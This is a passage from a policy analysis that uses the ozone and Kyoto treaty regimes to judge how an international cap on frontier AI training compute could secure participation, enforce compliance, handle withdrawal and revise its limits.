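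Access to models that run on the supplier's own computers is probably the safest valuable benefit to share, because the supplier can withdraw it from a country that breaks the agreement. But this also makes access less attractive as a payment, since a government may not want its hospitals or schools to depend on a service that a foreign power can switch off. Some developers also let anyone download capable models for free, which may weaken the offer. Access then gives countries a reason to cooperate only if the shared models are clearly better than the free ones, and better models carry more risk.

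Side payments could also encourage extortion. If countries received benefits for giving up large data centres, a government with no serious AI programme might announce a data centre just to be paid to cancel it. Donors could limit this by offering the same terms to every country that accepts inspection, whether or not it has made threats. That would cost more, because much of the benefit would go to countries that were never going to build anything.

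### Paying the country in the lead

The United States and China would give up much more under a cap on training compute. Pledges to the Multilateral Fund over 35 years total about $5 billion, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta each invest more than that in a typical month. No plausible fund could cover the incremental costs of a cap that stopped these companies from training larger models.

A bargain between the two governments might still be possible, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. In the earlier game, each state gains 6 from unrestricted development, and each developer creates an expected loss of 8 for both states. Suppose that the leader also gains 12 from being ahead and its rival loses 12. If both develop AI, the leader ends up with 2 and the rival with −22. A cap that removed the lead would leave both with 0. The leader would accept the cap for any payment above 2,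 and the rival would still be better off paying any amount below 22.

If both governments instead think the risk is negligible, the leader gets 18 without an agreement and the rival gets −6. The leader would want at least 18 to accept the cap, but the rival would pay no more than 6, so no payment can satisfy both. With these numbers, a bargain is possible only if each developer creates an expected loss of more than 3 for each state. The size of the lead affects the size of the payment but not whether a bargain exists, because whatever one side gains from the lead, the other loses.

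Even then, cash would be awkward. China would be financing a military rival, and an American president would have to explain why the country had sold its lead. Concessions on trade or on China's exports of rare earths, which many American manufacturers need, seem more realistic. But either country could later withdraw a concession. A lost lead might be hard to regain, so the United States would probably want concessions in advance, while China would want to see the limits working before it made any.

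## Participation, enforcement and withdrawal

Payments reward a state for joining a treaty. A treaty can also penalize states for staying outside, breaking the rules or leaving. Few environmental treaties do this, and the ozone regime is the main exception.

### Why coalitions stay small

Even if governments always kept their promises, they might achieve little because few would promise anything costly. Scott Barrett, one of the economists behind the threshold experiments, showed this with a simple model. Each country's restraint costs it c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit b. If k countries hold back together, each receives kb − c, so they will do it only if kb is at least c. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett proved that the size of the stable coalition is the smallest k that meets this condition.

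Suppose each country that holds back gives every country, itself included, a benefit b of 1, at a cost c to itself of 2.5. Two countries that held back would each lose 0.5, so they would not do it. Three would each gain 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop holding back and it would get 0 instead of 0.5, so it stays. A fourth country already receives 3 from the others' restraint and would get only 1.5 as a member, so it does not join. The coalition therefore stops at three, whether the world has 5 countries or 100. It produces 60 per cent of the gain from full cooperation in a world of 5, but only 3 per cent in a world of 100.

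In this model, a higher cost makes the coalition larger but less useful, so cooperation is nearly universal only when there is little to gain from it. If c were 99.5, all 100 countries would have to hold back before any of them benefited, and each would then gain only 0.5.

When c is 2.5, a threat by 100 countries to abandon the treaty if any of them leaves is not credible, because the 99 remaining countries would each have to give up a gain of 96.5 to carry it out. A country thinking of leaving knows that the others would rather continue without it. Barrett found the same limit on full cooperation when he let countries punish each other over many rounds.

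The model assumes that members always comply, so cheating does not explain why the coalition stays small. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider, so a treaty that can deter its members from leaving can also deter them from cheating.

The model assumes identical countries, but real ones differ greatly, and some will act alone. Other economists have built models with larger stable coalitions, for example when members can commit for a fixed period. The number three should not be taken literally, but the reason for it applies widely. Once a few countries are contributing, the next one gains more by staying out than by joining.

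### How the ozone treaty made it costly to stay out

In Barrett's model, outsiders lose nothing by staying out. The Montreal Protocol penalises them by restricting trade. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members have had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members since 1990 and exports to them since 1993. Members also may not subsidise exports to them of technology for making the gases. A non-member is exempt from the ban if the members find that it follows the rules anyway and reports its data.

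The Montreal Protocol's original export rule was narrower. UNEP's copy of the 1987 text bans only developing-country members from exporting to non-members. Industrialised members could still do so, but from 1993 no member could subtract those exports when calculating its consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. If a member made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member, it was counted as consuming 100 tonnes, not 80, so the sale used up part of its allowance. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

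A trade ban can be added to the model by keeping b at 1 and c at 2.5 and having an outsider lose 0.1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. With three members, an outsider gets 2.7 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With 20 members, it gets 18 by staying out and 18.5 by joining, so it joins. The two payoffs are equal at 15 members. Beyond that point, each new member increases the advantage of joining, and all 100 countries end up in the treaty.

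Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point in the ozone regime, where the refrigerant market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined. But a trade ban cannot bring in the first 15 members. In the ozone regime, those were rich countries that had their own reasons to act. According to Bertelsen (2024), in *Lessons for Climate Action*, 46 mostly industrialised countries joined in the late 1980s, and ratification was universal by 2009. Bertelsen runs a group that campaigns for carbon tariffs, so he has an interest in crediting trade measures.

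In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) reports that members never had to impose the ban. He thinks outsiders believed the threat because carrying it out would have benefited members by keeping CFC production from moving abroad. This is plausible, but it is hard to measure the effect of a threat that nobody carried out, and the Multilateral Fund began to offer money at about the same time.

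### Kyoto's penalties and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol did not restrict trade with non-members, and its penalties for members were weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much between 2008 and 2012 was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. As Barrett points out, the country would have had to inflict this penalty on itself. Each government had to agree to its own target for the next period, so it could hold out for one that was 130 tonnes looser, or accept a strict target and miss that one too. The penalty was also not legally binding, because making it binding required an amendment that the parties never adopted.

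Other members could also stop the offender from trading carbon credits. But shutting out a large seller would raise the price of credits and hurt the members that needed to buy them, while shutting out a large buyer would lower the price and hurt the sellers.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules avoid this difficulty. In 2002, the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and a WTO panel found that they broke the rules. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start, less than a year before the 2004 election.

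*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* calls the WTO's method "club reciprocity", because members can deny a benefit to the offender alone. Under "collective reciprocity", members can respond only by cutting their own emissions less, which harms everyone. The study found no detectable effect of Kyoto or Paris on emissions. With the same methods, it found that HFC emissions fell sharply in countries that accepted the Kigali Amendment, which uses the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. The contrast fits the theory, but HFCs are far easier to replace than fossil fuels, so the trade rules may explain only part of the difference.

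Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol shows that a country may leave a treaty when leaving is easier than complying. Canada had promised to emit 6 per cent less than in 1990, but in 2005 it emitted 25 per cent more, not counting forests and land use. In December 2011, its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave. He argued that the protocol would not work because it did not commit the United States and China to any cuts (IISD, 2011).

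Kent also said that leaving would save $14 billion. Curry and McCarthy (2011) report that this was the cost of the foreign carbon credits Canada would have needed to meet its target, although Maclean's describes it as penalties. The United Nations (2011) received Canada's notice on December 15, 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the end of the period the target covered. The finding that all 36 full participants complied with Kyoto therefore leaves out Canada, which had one of the largest gaps between its emissions and its target.

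A stronger penalty might not have helped, because Canada could have left sooner or refused to join. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to secure participation, compliance and deep cuts together, and that negotiators who fix one tend to weaken another. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. The credit kept both countries in the treaty at the time, but it reduced what the treaty required.

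### How much carbon leaked

If only some countries restrict an activity, part of it may move to the others. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, looked for this shift in trade data from 1995 to 2007. For 40 countries and 12 industries, they calculated the carbon dioxide that factories and their domestic suppliers released in making the goods each country sold to each of the others. They then examined how trade between the same two countries changed when one of them accepted a Kyoto target.

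Countries with targets imported about 8 per cent more carbon in goods from countries without targets than they otherwise would have, and those imports became about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. The evidence was robust for at least five of the 12 industries, including metals, paper, and the group that contains cement and glass. Wood products and textiles seemed unaffected.

The 8 per cent is the increase in the carbon contained in imports from uncommitted countries, not the share of Kyoto's cuts that leaked, which also depends on the size of the cuts. Suppose a country's imports from uncommitted countries contain 108 tonnes of carbon instead of 100. The extra 8 tonnes would offset a tenth of an 80-tonne cut in the country's own emissions, but all of an 8-tonne cut. Most computer simulations had predicted that 5 to 40 per cent of the cuts would leak, although one put the figure as high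 as 130 per cent, which would mean that the treaty increased global emissions.

Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions in committed countries by 7 per cent but did not reduce their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods. That would mean leakage cancelled the whole benefit. But the 7 per cent is in the range that Almer and Winkler consider spurious. If Kyoto hardly reduced domestic emissions, leakage is not needed to explain the unchanged footprints.

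Other studies suggest less leakage. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* puts it at slightly above 4 per cent of the carbon in trade, and shows that Eastern European countries strongly affect Aichele and Felbermayr's result. Wang (2019) found that countries with targets exported less to the United States in carbon-intensive industries, but found little evidence that countries without targets specialised in those industries. Kyoto's effect is also hard to isolate because most committed countries ratified in 2002, just after China joined the WTO and began to export far more. Kyoto probably caused some leakage in heavy industry, but the amount is uncertain.

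### Managing breaches or punishing them

Canada's withdrawal bears on a long dispute about why states break treaties. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to a lack of money or skilled staff, or to unclear treaty text, and thought other members should respond with aid, advice and clearer rules. They noted that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, and Barrett quotes their view that sanctions are "likely to be ineffective when used".

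Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance is high and sanctions are rare, but argued that states comply because they mostly sign shallow treaties, which ask for little more than they would do anyway. They argued that deeper treaties would tempt states to cheat and so would need enforcement. If they are right, success in managing breaches of shallow treaties is not evidence that the same approach would work for deep ones.

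Each side has a good example. Russia and its neighbours were poor and in economic collapse when they missed their 1990s deadline for ending CFC production, and conditional aid brought them into compliance. Canada was rich and well administered, but it had ratified a demanding target without adopting the policies to meet it, and technical advice would not have changed that.

Barrett thinks both sides overlook part of the problem. Abram and Antonia Chayes considered compliance separately from the decision to join, while Downs and colleagues treated breaking a treaty and staying outside it as the same thing. Under international law, states are expected to comply with the treaties they have joined, but they are not obliged to join. Even if every state complied, the coalition in Barrett's model would still have three members.

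Using the International Regimes Database, Breitmeier and colleagues report that neither the shallowness of treaties nor the management of breaches could explain the pattern of compliance. In 52 of the 80 instances where states met or exceeded the requirements, experts judged that the regime had a large effect on their behaviour, which should seldom happen if treaties are mostly shallow. Compliance depended on incentives, the regime's design, the rule of law and whether states saw the rules as legitimate.

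This does not refute the case for enforcement. The database covers only treaties that states were willing to sign, which may include few deep ones, and an expert could credit a regime with a large effect even if its aims were modest. Hoffman and colleagues' finding in favour of enforcement rests on two treaties, so it cannot settle the question either. The right remedy probably depends on why a state breaches a treaty. Money helps if the government cannot comply, but a government that does not want to comply will do so only if it stands to lose something by refusing.

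### What an AI agreement could withhold

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to withhold from countries outside an AI agreement. Belfield treats access to them as a key incentive in all four institutions he proposes. Within countries, he would have governments let a company gather a large number of chips only if the company submitted to regulation. He thinks training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 and would then need tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people. As training runs grow, it becomes harder for a country to do without the main suppliers.

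| What members could withhold | Whom it would hurt most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | States without a chip industry | Outsiders keep the chips they already own |
| Equipment for making chips | States trying to build a chip industry | It may take years to have an effect |
| Rented computing power | Companies without large data centres | Outsiders can rent from each other |
| Markets for AI services | Commercial developers based outside | It would not stop a military programme |

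These measures would work best against a country that has no frontier AI industry and wants one. Such a country might host a developer that moved there to escape the rules, but the developer would have no supply of new chips. Members could also refuse to buy the developer's services, which would cut it off from most of its customers if most large economies belonged to the agreement.

Members would find it harder to restrict goods that outsiders made using a forbidden model. The ozone regime faced a similar question over products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties considered restricting imports of these too, but their experts judged it impracticable. A customs officer would have even less chance of telling whether a forbidden model was used to design a drug or write software.

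Chip access gives members less leverage over China than over smaller countries. The United States already restricts sales to China, so a threat to withhold chips would change little. It could offer to lift the restrictions in return for Chinese participation, but that would be a side payment with the risks described earlier. Export controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Outsiders to the Montreal Protocol saw their market shrink as others joined, but an outsider that learns to make its own chips becomes harder to pressure every year and may start to supply other outsiders.

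The chip ban would also cost members more than the CFC ban did. Companies in member countries were already giving up CFCs and could sell the substitutes, but a chipmaker that turns away a foreign customer just loses the sale. Its government would have to keep enforcing the ban against its own industry's wishes.

### Whether two powers are enough

Barrett's model gives some reason for optimism about a small AI agreement. With only two countries, full cooperation is always stable if both gain from it, because the agreement ends if either leaves. The United States and China would therefore avoid the problem that arises among 100 countries, where the other 99 prefer to keep cooperating after one leaves.

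Rivalry makes the threat to resume development more credible. In the game from the section on malignancy, a state that holds back while its rival develops gets −13, but only −10 if it develops too, so it would resume at once, and the rival knows this. A rival that cheats gets 3 for one round, then −10 in every round until they restore the agreement. If it had complied, it would have got 0 in every round. If both governments expect to face each other for many rounds, neither should cheat.

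Restoring the agreement would require a way to make up for the violation. Barrett uses a strategy called "Getting Even", under which a country that cheated for 20 rounds must cooperate for 20 rounds while the other does not. In an AI agreement, a country that had trained above the cap for six months might have to stop while its rival trained above it for six months. The rival would catch up, and both would then return to the cap.

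Letting the other country catch up after a violation works only if doing so can undo the cheater's advantage. If six months of forbidden training produced a system that gave its owner a lasting military lead, the owner would have no reason to wait for its rival to catch up. Catching up is also dangerous, because the rival would have to train the kind of model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

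If a single dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe, American and Chinese restraint would also provide little safety once a third state had built one. The two would need at least the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines to join them, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A coalition with every important supplier could leave out most of the world for some time and still control what outsiders could train.

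Punishing the United States or China would be harder. The UN Security Council could not do it, since both have a veto. The European Union influenced the United States in a dispute over steel by threatening tariffs on oranges, but a government that believed it was about to gain a decisive lead in AI would probably accept much higher tariffs. China could withhold rare earths and the United States could withhold technology, but each would harm its own companies.

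Finke mentions a more direct method, in which members jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI data centres and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. He does not assume that governments will build such a system. In the scenario he analyses, the great powers face only minor material penalties and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol despite its good reputation for keeping treaties.

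### Leakage through open models and distillation

Developers could avoid a compute cap by moving their data centres abroad, much as steelmaking can move to a country without a carbon price. AI capabilities can also cross borders even if no data centre moves.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company in a member country could train such a model just below the compute cap and release it without breaking any rule. A developer outside the agreement could then continue training the model without repeating the original work. If the cap is 100 units of compute, the outsider could add 20 of its own and get a model that would have been illegal to train from scratch inside the agreement. To prevent this, members would have to restrict what their companies release as well as what they train, or set the cap low enough to leave room for further training by outsiders.

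In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer only needs to ask the stronger model many questions, so that model can stay on its owner's computers. Distillation lets an outsider reach a given capability with less compute than the original developer used. The owner can limit each customer's use and look for suspicious patterns, but a determined outsider can spread its questions over many accounts. Members that offered poorer countries access to their models as a side payment would also give those countries a chance to distil the models.

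Both kinds of leakage differ from the kind that Aichele and Felbermayr measured. When committed countries make less steel, others may make more. But a cap on AI would slow any countries that never signed it but depend on copying the leaders, because the leaders would produce fewer advances to copy.

That effect would not last indefinitely. Once outsiders caught up with the capped models, they would have to advance on their own, and their ability to do so would depend on their chips. A single copy of a dangerous model can also be enough to undo the agreement, whereas carbon leakage cancels only part of a cut. Nobody has an estimate for AI comparable to the 8 per cent for Kyoto, and researchers could hardly make one before an agreement exists.

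### Leaving an AI agreement

Governments will hesitate to accept a cap on AI if they cannot leave it, but an easy exit would make the cap less valuable to other governments. Finke surveyed how earlier arms control and environmental treaties dealt with this. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave, and none specifies conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and ends.

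| Agreement | Notice a state must give | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, after a minimum term | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea, though many states do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
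| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | One year, after the first four years | None |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | Six months | None |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | None |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

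Most of the arms control treaties let a state withdraw only if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. In practice the state decides this for itself. It has to explain its decision, but the condition has not stopped any state from leaving. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush said the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea blamed hostile American policy when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

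Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a compute cap. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free of the cap at about the time the outsider could start training. Four months is also fairly ordinary, since 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

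The notice period would have to be shorter if companies could build data centres faster. It could be longer if members could detect an outsider's data centre early or cut off its chip supply. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Members would worry more about a departing member than about the outside threat in Finke's scenario. A departing member would already own data centres and could spend the four-month notice period preparing a training run. At the speeds used in the section on verification, 100,000 chips would then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four weeks. A rival could limit this head start to one day by giving notice the day after. That would reduce the danger to both, but it also means that one withdrawal would probably end the agreement.

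A fixed term, which Finke would set at five years, would give governments another way out. If the members could not then agree on conditions for relaxing the cap, they could extend it for two years or let it end. Barrett criticised Kyoto's five-year targets because a coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years, so its owner has little reason to change plans for a short-lived rule. AI chips become outdated much sooner, which makes five years a more meaningful period. But a developer that expected the cap to expire could stockpile chips and improve its algorithms in the meantime, then train a far larger model as soon as the cap ended.

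What a state would lose by leaving also limits every other penalty in the agreement, since a state that faces a harsher punishment for cheating can withdraw instead. A country that left the ozone regime would lose its trade in the controlled gases with nearly every other country, whereas one that left a compute cap would keep its data centres, its engineers and what it had learned from other members' models. Members could stop delivering chips to it and close their markets to it, which might be enough to keep a smaller state in the agreement. The United States has the most to gain from leaving, and a loss of chip deliveries would hurt it least as long as its companies designed the best chips and its allies continued to make them.

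## Institutional capacity: power, voting rules and the revision of rules

Institutional capacity is a regime's ability to make decisions, gather knowledge, administer its rules and revise them. The decisions include how much a treaty's fund will pay, what its inspectors will look for and when its limits should change. An AI agreement would need a lot of this capacity, because the technology would change soon after governments signed.

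### What the researchers measured

The Oslo-Seattle team thought a regime's ability to solve problems depended on its institutions, the distribution of power among its members, and informal leadership, meaning the skill and energy of the people who broker agreements. Breitmeier and colleagues scored the institutions by combining ratings of the decision rule, any fast-track options for bypassing slow procedures, the role of the secretariat, and the role of conference presidents and committee chairs.

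The Oslo-Seattle team scored power by whether pushers or laggards held the stronger position. It distinguished power over the regulated activity, such as a large whaling fleet, from power in the negotiations, which a country with no ships may still have through its votes and good diplomats. The team mostly used the first kind.

The comparison does not estimate the effect of leadership separately, although case studies often stress its importance. Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP during the ozone negotiations, brought small groups of delegates together to work out compromises. An average over secretariats and chairs can't show how much difference one such person made.

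The International Regimes Database has no comparable index of institutions, but its experts rated how deep and dense each regime's rules were and whether they were legally binding. Dense rules cover many aspects of an activity in detail. The table gives the average partial correlations. A dash means the comparison gives no figure.

| Feature of the regime | Behaviour change (Oslo-Seattle) | Closeness to the optimum (Oslo-Seattle) | Compliance (International Regimes Database) | Change in the problem (International Regimes Database) |
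|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Power in favour of pushers | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Index of institutional capacity | 0.20 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Functions under joint control | 0.46 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Deep and dense rules | – | – | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legally binding rules | – | – | 0.05 | −0.27 |

In the Oslo-Seattle cases, Breitmeier and colleagues conclude that pusher power did most to change behaviour and that institutional capacity was the key to solving the problem. The regressions support this, but the estimates are imprecise. For behaviour change, the coefficient on power was between 0.73 and 1.06 in three models, and it was significant at the 10 per cent level or better in two of them. The largest coefficient, 1.06 (standard error 0.51), implies that each step towards the pushers on the power scale multiplied the odds of substantial change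 by 2.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.05 to 7.9).

For problem-solving, the coefficient on institutional capacity was 1.82 (standard error 0.93) in one model and 2.69 (1.43) in another. The first estimate implies that each step up the index multiplies the odds of success by about six, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 (no effect) to 38. These models had at most 32 cases, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

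Majority voting was hardly correlated with success in the Oslo-Seattle cases, although the index that includes it was. This suggests that the fast-track options, the secretariat or the chairs mattered more than the voting rule, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also rests on few cases of majority voting, since only about five of the Oslo-Seattle cases (12 per cent) used it. The share in the larger database was 18 per cent.

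Regimes that decide by consensus can still be effective. Where such regimes saw their problem improve considerably, experts rated the regime's influence as very strong in 26 per cent of cases and significant in another 44 per cent.

### Why deep rules did well

Deep and dense rules were the most consistent predictor of success in the International Regimes Database. In four models of compliance, their coefficient ranged from 1.43 to 2.35, so each step up the scale of depth and density multiplied the odds of a high score by between 4 and 10. In five models of change in the problem, the coefficient ranged from 0.70 to 1.44, so each step multiplied the odds by between 2 and 4. All nine coefficients were significant at the 5 per cent level or better.

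This eases the worry that demanding rules only lead to cheating, but part of the result for compliance comes from the scoring method. The score multiplies states' compliance by the regime's influence on it, so shallow treaties can hardly score well. If experts rate both from 1 to 5, a shallow treaty that everyone would have obeyed anyway gets 5 × 1 = 5, while a deep treaty that states mostly obey, largely because of the regime, gets 4 × 4 = 16.

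Success may also lead to deeper rules, because parties add obligations once the first ones have worked. Breitmeier and colleagues acknowledge that rules may deepen as a regime matures, but note that regimes also differed in depth from the outset. In their analysis of combinations, shallow rules were part of every pathway to failure where they could have appeared, while the pathways to success were mixed. They infer that avoiding very shallow rules matters more than having the deepest ones. An AI incident channel that obliges nobody to report anything would count as very shallow.

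### Binding rules and weaker results

Regimes with legally binding rules contributed less to solving their problems. Their odds of making a large contribution were about 70 per cent lower, with coefficients of −1.26 (standard error 0.51) in one model and −1.20 in another. Binding rules had no clear effect on compliance.

Binding law can be associated with smaller results without causing them. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that governments become more reluctant to bind themselves as the rules become more demanding. Suppose ministers declare, without legal force, that they will cut a pollutant by 50 per cent, and they achieve 25. In a neighbouring region, governments sign a binding treaty to cut it by 10 per cent and achieve all 10. The ministers made the larger cut despite missing their target, but legal force may still have made the treaty's members more reliable.

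Ministers from countries around the North Sea declared in 1987 that by 1995 they would roughly halve the nutrients and several dangerous substances reaching the sea. The declaration had no legal force and was more ambitious than the binding rules the same countries had managed to agree on.

If this explanation were complete, binding rules should also be clearly shallower than non-binding ones, but Breitmeier and colleagues found only weak support for that. As with penalties, governments may also insist on legal force mainly for harder problems. Regimes that scored high on compliance also contributed less to solving the problem, with a coefficient of −1.13. This result fits the first explanation better, since cautious treaties are easier to obey.

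For AI, the result suggests that negotiators could lose more than they gain by weakening a limit to make it legally binding. They could begin with a demanding political declaration and give it legal force later, provided the parties have some other way of checking on each other in the meantime. The result is weak support for relying on voluntary commitments such as the White House accord.

### When power helps

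A strong position for pushers was associated with more success in the Oslo-Seattle cases but slightly less in the larger International Regimes Database. This difference may come partly from the coding, since researchers assigned the power scores in the larger database specially for this comparison. They judged that pushers had the advantage in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent in the Oslo-Seattle project. Where the ratings of the same regime differed, the pushers' position was usually stronger in the larger database. In regressions on that database, the negative effect disappeared, and power had a weak positive association with compliance that could easily be chance.

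Breitmeier and colleagues then separated problems by how far states' interests clashed.

| Correlation of pusher power with | Interests clash most | Interests largely converge |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| Change in the problem | 0.09 | −0.51 |

This makes sense for compliance. If states want different things, powerful pushers can press the others to accept the rules, whereas states that already agree don't need pressing. The association between pusher power and less progress on problems where interests converge is harder to explain, and that figure (−0.51) is the only one of the four reported as statistically significant.

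But the pattern reverses if malignancy is measured by how strongly states are tempted to break the rules instead of by how incompatible their interests are. States have incompatible interests when they disagree about where to set a limit, but even states that agree on a limit may each want to exceed it in secret. A cap on training compute would involve both problems, so the two versions of the finding give opposite predictions for it, and neither deserves much confidence.

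In a 2008 study of the Oslo-Seattle cases, Underdal found that moving from consensus to majority voting improved effectiveness mainly, and perhaps only, where power already favoured the pushers. The larger database shows a similar but weaker pattern when the outcome measured is change in the problem. Majority voting lets pushers who already have a strong position turn it into rules, but it doesn't create that position.

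### How the ozone regime revised its limits

Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as later amended, the parties can use a majority vote to tighten limits on substances already covered. These changes, called adjustments, are faster because each country does not have to ratify them.

The process starts with assessments by the regime's scientific and technical panels. The secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it.

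Under the original 1987 voting rule, the two thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest users a collective veto. The 1990 amendments replaced this requirement with the separate majorities, at the same time as developing countries won their fund.

The table shows how the parties tightened the cuts for industrialised countries. The percentages are reductions from 1986 levels. The cuts exempted uses the parties considered essential and some supplies to developing countries.

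| Agreed | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | 50% by 1995, 100% by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996 | 100% by 1994 |

The parties adjusted the limits again in 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The 2007 adjustment moved the developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs, the substitutes that also deplete ozone, from 2040 to 2030, except for a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

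These changes took effect quickly by the standards of international law. The London cuts, adopted on June 29, 1990, took effect on March 7, 1991, according to the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen cuts took effect ten months after they were adopted. The cuts agreed in Vienna on December 7, 1995, took eight months, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

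Adding a new group of substances takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs on October 15, 2016, and it came into force for Canada more than two years later, on January 1, 2019 (Canada Treaty Series, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*, 2019).

The same regime therefore changed its rules about three times as fast by adjustment as by the Kigali Amendment. This is good evidence that adjustment is faster, but weaker evidence that it made governments willing to cut more. Between 1987 and 1992, scientists firmly tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and companies developed substitutes. Governments that wanted faster cuts might have agreed to them under slower rules too, only later. In practice, the parties adopted their adjustments by consensus, so the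 option of a vote mattered at most as a threat.

### Pushers and laggards in 2026

The most visible pushers on AI are middle-sized countries. On September 21, 2026, Finland and Norway published a two-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission signed it, along with leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

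The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Some of these countries are hard to call laggards. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that France had asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security, and that President Macron had discussed regulation with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. The leaders interviewed for the article saw the United States as reluctant to address AI's risks.

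*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says the technology must develop under human control. China also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Its stated position is therefore closer to that of the pushers, but it did not sign the September appeal, and its position on a binding limit is untested.

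A state's role also depends on the agreement. The United States is the main laggard on global regulation but a pusher on the incident channel, which it proposed. This is another reason to expect the channel to make more progress than a compute cap.

The supporters of the September appeal are weak by the measure that the Oslo-Seattle team mostly used, because few of the companies that train frontier models are based in their countries. They do have some power over frontier AI, since the Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines and the European Union can set conditions for selling AI services in its large market. They might easily win a UN vote, but Underdal's finding suggests that such a majority would achieve little while the country with the leading developers opposed it.

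Weighted voting would not solve this. If AI limits needed the support of states with half the world's frontier compute, much as the original ozone rule required the support of states with half of consumption, the United States could probably block any proposal alone. Without that requirement, it could be outvoted, and might then leave or refuse to join.

### What the existing AI bodies can do

The nearest thing to a standing international organisation for frontier AI safety is a network of government testing institutes. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea,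 Singapore, Britain and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026, compared tools for testing AI agents and completed their first guidance on good practice.

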